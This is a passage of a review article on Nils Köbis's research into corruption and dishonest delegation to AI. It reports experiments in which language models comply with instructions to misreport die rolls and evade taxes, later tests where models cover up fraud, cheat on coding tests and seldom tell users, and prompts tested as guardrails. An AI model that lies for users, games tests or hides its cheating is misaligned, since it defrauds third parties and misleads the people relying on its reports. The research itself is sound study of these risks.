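The reasons for concern resemble Köbis's reasons for worrying about machine delegates. According to HSE University's summary, *A report on corruption risks arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, officials can blame the system, investigators may struggle to establish who is responsible, and the victims are far away. Köbis and colleagues recommend mandatory audits of AI models, auditor access to code and data, and anti-corruption training for programmers and data scientists, who have gained power that officials used to hold.

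In the more hopeful article, *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022) explain why AI appeals to people who fight corruption. It can search more data, such as leaked records of shell companies, than any investigator can. It also doesn't take bribes, which matters most in countries where the police and prosecutors are corrupt, because the usual remedy, more enforcement, gives those officials more power.

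Reliable training data is hard to find. A project in Brazil used past convictions to calculate a corruption score for individuals, but if prosecutors go after their political opponents, an algorithm trained on their cases will reproduce that bias. Errors can also do harm, since a missed case lets a corrupt official carry on and a false alarm can ruin an innocent person's reputation before any trial.

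Köbis and colleagues argue that much depends on who controls the tool. Governments use AI from the top down to monitor officials and citizens. China's "Zero Trust" project combined 150 protected databases, including bank statements and property transfers, to estimate how likely individual officials were to be corrupt. China has more than 60 million public employees, so a system that wrongly flagged only one honest official in a hundred could put roughly 600,000 innocent people under suspicion. A government could also use the tool against its critics by choosing which of the flagged people to pursue.

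Citizens, journalists and civil society groups use AI from the bottom up to monitor the government. In Ukraine, the Dozorro portal flags public contracts with a high risk of corruption. In Brazil, a program called Rosie checked politicians' expense claims and posted suspicious ones on Twitter, inviting followers to investigate. Köbis and his coauthors are more optimistic about these tools than about top-down ones because bottom-up tools can shift power away from those who already have it.

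Their preference is plausible, but it rests on examples rather than a comparison of results. Bottom-up tools depend on data that governments may refuse to release, and public interest often fades. The website of a Nigerian project that let truckers report demands for bribes, for example, had gone offline by 2022. A program that publicly names politicians also risks the damage to innocent people that the article warns about. Putting citizens in charge makes political abuse less likely without improving the algorithm's accuracy.

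In *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, Resimić (2025) finds growing use of language models in anti-corruption work, but still lists four practical obstacles: poor data, opaque models, privacy risks and institutions that lack the capacity to use the tools.

### Bribery across 18 nations

Köbis continued to study bribery that didn't involve machines. "Conditional bribery", which he published in April 2023 with Shalvi, Irlenbusch and two other colleagues, examined whether a person's willingness to bribe depends on the other party's nationality. He described the study in the Nautilus article *When are we OK with getting bribed?*.

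The researchers recruited representative samples from 18 nations. Their game resembled the license game in South Africa, except that each bribe reduced a donation to a charity working against climate change instead of costing every player money. Every participant made one decision as a citizen and one as an official for a partner from each nation, and the choices affected real payments.

People adjusted their behavior to their partner's country. Even participants from countries with little reputation for bribery were quite willing to offer a bribe to someone from a country known for it. Across nations, their choices closely matched an index in which business experts rate how likely companies from each country are to pay bribes abroad. The Netherlands does well on this index, and Russia and China are near the bottom.

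Taking a partner's nationality into account makes financial sense for citizens, who risked a refusal. Officials faced no such risk, yet they did it too. In the South African poster study, officials had also seemed to respond to beliefs that should not have affected their earnings. Köbis suggests that a bribe feels easier to justify when it comes from someone whose compatriots are thought to bribe all the time, though he told Nautilus, "We don't have direct data to back it up."

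The results contradict the idea that some nations are simply corrupt and others honest, since the same people bribed some partners and not others. They are less informative about how much nationality matters in a real deal. Participants made one decision after another about partners from different countries, which drew attention to nationality, whereas a real briber may know the official or have heard what others paid. The beliefs behind their choices were also partly wrong, as they expected Russians to accept bribes very often, but the Russians in the study did so much less. Köbis proposes reducing bribery by correcting such stereotypes, which would apply the idea behind his South African posters to entire countries.

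## Duisburg: the delegation study, policy views and present work, 2023–2026

In 2023 Köbis moved from Berlin to the Ruhr region to join RC Trust, which universities in Bochum, Dortmund and Duisburg-Essen had set up two years earlier. He also took a professorship in Duisburg-Essen's computer science faculty, an unusual post for a social psychologist. The three universities' alliance, UA Ruhr, announced his appointment in *Nils Köbis researches the influence of AI on ethical behavior*. He remains an affiliated researcher at the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, according to his RC Trust profile page, *Prof. Dr. Nils Köbis*.

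According to RC Trust's *HUAM is a place to experiment and grow*, his group has three postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students, and combines psychology, economics and computer science. Its members use experiments, large surveys and experience sampling, which involves asking people short questions repeatedly as they go about their day.

### Cheating through a machine

The main publication of his Duisburg years, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature and reported 13 experiments. It grew out of a project that began in Berlin in 2022. Köbis led the project with Zoe Rahwan, who studies ethical decision-making at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and Iyad Rahwan and Bonnefon supervised. According to the institute's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase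 dishonest behavior*, more than 8,000 people took part.

Köbis had argued in 2021 that machine delegates make dishonesty easy, but most of his evidence came from human delegates. The Nature article makes two predictions, both based on the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. First, a principal, the person who hands over a task, should feel less of this discomfort when a machine will cheat without an explicit order. Second, machines should follow dishonest orders more often than human agents do, unless they have guardrails against it, because they don't feel the discomfort that may lead a human to refuse.

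In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent per dot reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. (Zoe Rahwan explains the task with payments of €2 and €6 in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, but the real stakes were far smaller.) Because the rolls appeared on a screen, the researchers could tell exactly who lied, which they could not have done with private rolls. People tend to be more honest when researchers can see their rolls.

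The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to let a simple program do it. Those who used a program instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Every report matches the roll | about 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | Every rule matches the roll | about 75% |
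| Choosing data to train the program | Picking the honest one of three datasets | about 50% |
| Setting a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Picking "maximize accuracy", one of seven settings | about 15% |

In the second experiment, with 801 people, delegating was optional. About half delegated regardless of the method they were given, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people who had to delegate in the first experiment.

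The result for rules surprised the researchers. Someone who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a two has stated the lie explicitly, so vagueness cannot explain why a quarter of this group cheated. Delegating the task seems to matter in itself, although writing a rule once may also feel less dishonest than making several false reports in a row.

The gaps between the three methods are harder to interpret than they look, because random choice would produce a different rate of honesty in each. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choice would give 14 percent, close to the rate the researchers found. It would give 33 percent for the datasets and practically zero for the rules. People using the dial were not choosing at random, since more than a quarter of them picked maximum profit, about twice what chance would produce. The main findings also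 hold when the researchers analyze the size of the reported numbers. Still, part of the drop from 50 to 15 percent may have occurred because the dial offered five ways to cheat a little and the datasets only one.

### Written instructions to people and to language models

People usually instruct today's AI systems in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a large language model (LLM). They also reported the rolls themselves. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. This is close to the figure for rules and far below the figure for the dial. Some participants asked indirectly. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who told the agent to do the right thing, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

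Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. This is an important limit on the claim that AI makes people dishonest. But the same people wrote both instructions, one after the other, so a wish to be consistent may have hidden a difference.

Human and machine agents did differ in how they carried out the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people as human agents and paid them 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted. When an instruction asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, 93 percent of the time. The gap remained when humans received the instructions meant for machines and machines received those meant for humans.

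The fourth study replaced the die with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by underreporting. The researchers excluded 41 likely bots, which they detected partly with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to name hazelnut as a favorite ice cream. They also excluded 257 people whose instructions made no sense, which left 695 participants.

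On average, these participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small, though Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would add up across a whole tax system. When participants asked for full evasion, human agents complied 26 percent of the time and machines 61 percent.

Those figures make the human agents look more principled than they were. When told to declare nothing in this game, human and machine agents alike refused outright in 35 percent of cases and declared the full income. In another 39 percent, the humans declared part of it, which the machines rarely did. Some of these people may have settled on a compromise, and others may have misread a vague instruction.

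In both studies, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend that people always have the option not to delegate. But the tasks were short and worth less than a dollar, so this preference may not hold for a real tax return, where delegating saves hours of work.

Agne Kajackaite, a behavioral economist at the University of Milan who was not involved, told Scientific American that the research was "well executed". She found it particularly interesting that people cheated more when they could nudge a machine toward lying without asking it to.

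### Six attempts at a guardrail

The researchers also tested whether a short message could stop LLMs from cheating. They gave 55 full-cheating instructions from the die-roll study to four models. Without any added message, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of them, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent.

One message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and another that misreporting the roll is dishonest. A third stated that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, where developers give a model standing instructions, or at the end of the user's text.

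The outright ban at the end of the user's text worked best. It was the only one of the six versions that made the three newer models mostly honest. GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models more strongly to please users, but this is a guess, since the study included only one older model for comparison. In the tax game, the models complied less to begin with, and the ban again worked best.

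Köbis told Scientific American that asking every user to forbid every possible misuse would not work on a large scale. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Zoe Rahwan said that someone who intends to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. Both objections are fair for a general-purpose chatbot but weaker for tax software, because its maker knows what users might lie about and could add the ban to every message automatically, as the researchers did.

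### Newer models

All four LLMs are now well out of date, and more recent tests show large differences between models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed 16 models in a scenario where protecting a company's profits meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions at least half the time. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to lie about a die roll, so a model that resists serious crime may still tell a petty lie when asked.

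Some models cheat without being asked. In *Tempted to cheat?* Köbis said that "current models still rely on human prompts to cheat", though he warned that this could change. His own article cited an experiment in which LLMs pursuing profit engaged in insider trading unprompted. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave seven 2026 models coding tasks that they could not solve honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. In Ozer's earlier study of the same models and tasks, two models never cheated and one cheated every time.

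In the new experiment, Ozer and colleagues varied what a scripted teammate posted in the group chat. Across all models, 62.9 percent of agents cheated when the teammate stayed silent, 66.2 percent when it admitted cheating, and 55.7 percent when it honestly reported the faulty test. The honest report had a larger effect than the admission of cheating, much as in Köbis's 2015 norm experiment with people.

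A person who delegates may never learn that the agent cheated. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which used the same kind of task, models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of the 264 cases where they cheated.

Cheating in these tests depended on the model and the task, so it is hard to defend any general claim about how readily "machines" cheat. None of the tests included human agents, so they do not show whether the gap between human and machine agents has narrowed.

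### Who should answer for it

Köbis divides responsibility for a machine's dishonesty into three layers: the user who encourages it, the developer who leaves out basic safeguards, and the design of the system through which people give instructions. A design cannot be held liable, so in practice responsibility for the third layer also falls to developers, or to companies that build products on their models. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, he argues that punishing bad outcomes is not enough. He wants regulators to require logs of what people delegate, stronger ethical defaults, and limits on vague, goal-only instructions, especially in sensitive fields such as finance and law enforcement.

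The concern about goals has real cases behind it. The Nature article mentions a rental-pricing program whose seller advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Landlords who use such a program don't have to propose price-fixing to one another. The US Justice Department sued the seller in 2024 over its pricing scheme.

Köbis's experiments support limits on goal-only instructions given through dials and similar controls. The case is weaker for chatbots, because people who wrote instructions could state a vague goal, yet they asked for about as much cheating as people who had to write exact rules. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce in a chat window and would take away much of what makes AI agents useful.

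*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, a follow-up by his former colleagues in Berlin, tested two other remedies. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues had 788 people set the same seven-point dial. Half could preview the exact numbers the program would report at each setting. Separately, half saw the original labels, "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", while the others saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

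The preview made no significant difference. The average setting was 4.28 with it and 4.09 without it, where 7 is the most dishonest. People did use the information, trying out more settings and predicting their earnings more accurately. The labels mattered much more:

| Labels on the dial | Average setting | Chose full honesty | Chose maximum cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy / profit | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
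| Honesty / cheating | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

With the original labels, these results closely match the 2025 finding for the dial. Part of the explanation for that finding was that people cheat because a vague instruction lets them avoid knowing what the machine will do. Showing them every false report should then have made them more honest, but it did not. This fits Köbis's AI-advice experiment, where disclosure did not help either. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the wording of the dial also played a part, since maximizing profit seems acceptable in a paid experiment. Köbis cites their work in the interview as evidence that small design choices matter.

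Honest labels also have limits. One in five people still chose maximum cheating when it was labeled that way on the dial, and few companies would put the word "cheating" on their own product unless a law required it.

In the same interview, his coauthor Zoe Rahwan questions his proposal for logs, pointing out that a log may show that a user typed "maximize my profit" but not whether this was an innocent goal or a veiled order to cheat. She is right about intent, but logs would still expose people who ask for fraud outright, such as the participant in the tax game who wrote "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." They would also record what the machine did, which may be enough where the law holds people liable for the result regardless of intent.

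Delegating may not protect people from the disapproval of others. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples totaling 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how acceptable various ways of dividing money were. Participants judged splits less appropriate when an LLM made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. Because participants rated the split and not the person who had delegated it, the experiments do not show who gets the blame.

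Köbis also thinks that the market rewards the wrong products. An AI system that bends the rules for its users may attract more of them than one that refuses, and he says that "ethics don't scale nearly as efficiently as profit does". He offers no sales or usage data for this. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion using a mathematical model. In the model, some people choose an AI that can only cooperate, because others can then trust them. Selfish people exploit this and do better, so cooperative people become rarer and demand for the restricted AI disappears. The outcome can be better if people are free to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. This suggests letting people see what kind of AI the other side is using, a remedy Köbis does not mention in the interview.

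### Work in 2026

In the die-roll task, people decide alone whether to lie. Köbis and Inês Terrucha, a postdoctoral researcher in his group, are now studying delegation in situations where people can help or exploit each other. Terrucha presented the first results in Japan in June 2026. RC Trust (2026) describes a preregistered program designed for 3,200 participants, who decide for themselves, have to delegate to an AI agent, or choose between the two.

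The program covers four games. In the Dictator Game, one person decides how to split money with another, who has no say. In the other three, the outcome depends on both players' choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the Stag-Hunt Game, cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate. In the Snowdrift Game, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but both lose if neither does it.

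Delegation made people more generous in the Dictator Game and less cooperative in the other three. The Dictator Game result is evidence against the view that handing a decision to a machine always makes people more selfish. The results may differ because the dictator has nobody to outwit, whereas players in the other games may be tempted to treat the machine as a tool for winning. Participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. These are early findings, and the announcement gives no effect sizes.

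The group also studies what it calls synthetic relationships, the bonds that people form with chatbots. In 2024 Köbis and Starke published an article with others on the risks of these relationships and ways to protect users. In August 2026 they published a review of whether such relationships can reduce loneliness, with A. Ventura and Francesca Righetti, who had co-supervised Köbis's doctorate. Köbis told UA Ruhr that developers cannot fully control what companion chatbots write, that an update may erase a bot's memory of its human partner, and that companies do not reveal what they do with the personal information users confide.

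Corruption remains part of his work. Carolina Gerli joined the group in April 2026 to study how AI can support anti-corruption work, transparency and accountability, according to RC Trust (2026). Her position is part of RESPOND, a project in the European Union's Horizon research program. Earlier that year, she, Köbis and the group's associate researcher Oksana Huss took part in a symposium in Doha on AI and anti-corruption, according to RC Trust's *Newsletter 2026_02* (2026).

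Köbis is also co-editing a special issue of the journal Computers in Human Behavior, "AI Ethics: A Psychological Perspective", with a submission deadline of 31 May 2026. It is meant to address questions such as when people follow or resist AI recommendations and how AI affects emotions such as guilt (RC Trust, 2026). His own research has not settled the question about guilt. The Nature article explains cheating by the discomfort it causes, but the moral emotions participants reported in all four studies showed no clear pattern. Engelmann and colleagues found that people reported little guilt however the dial was labeled.
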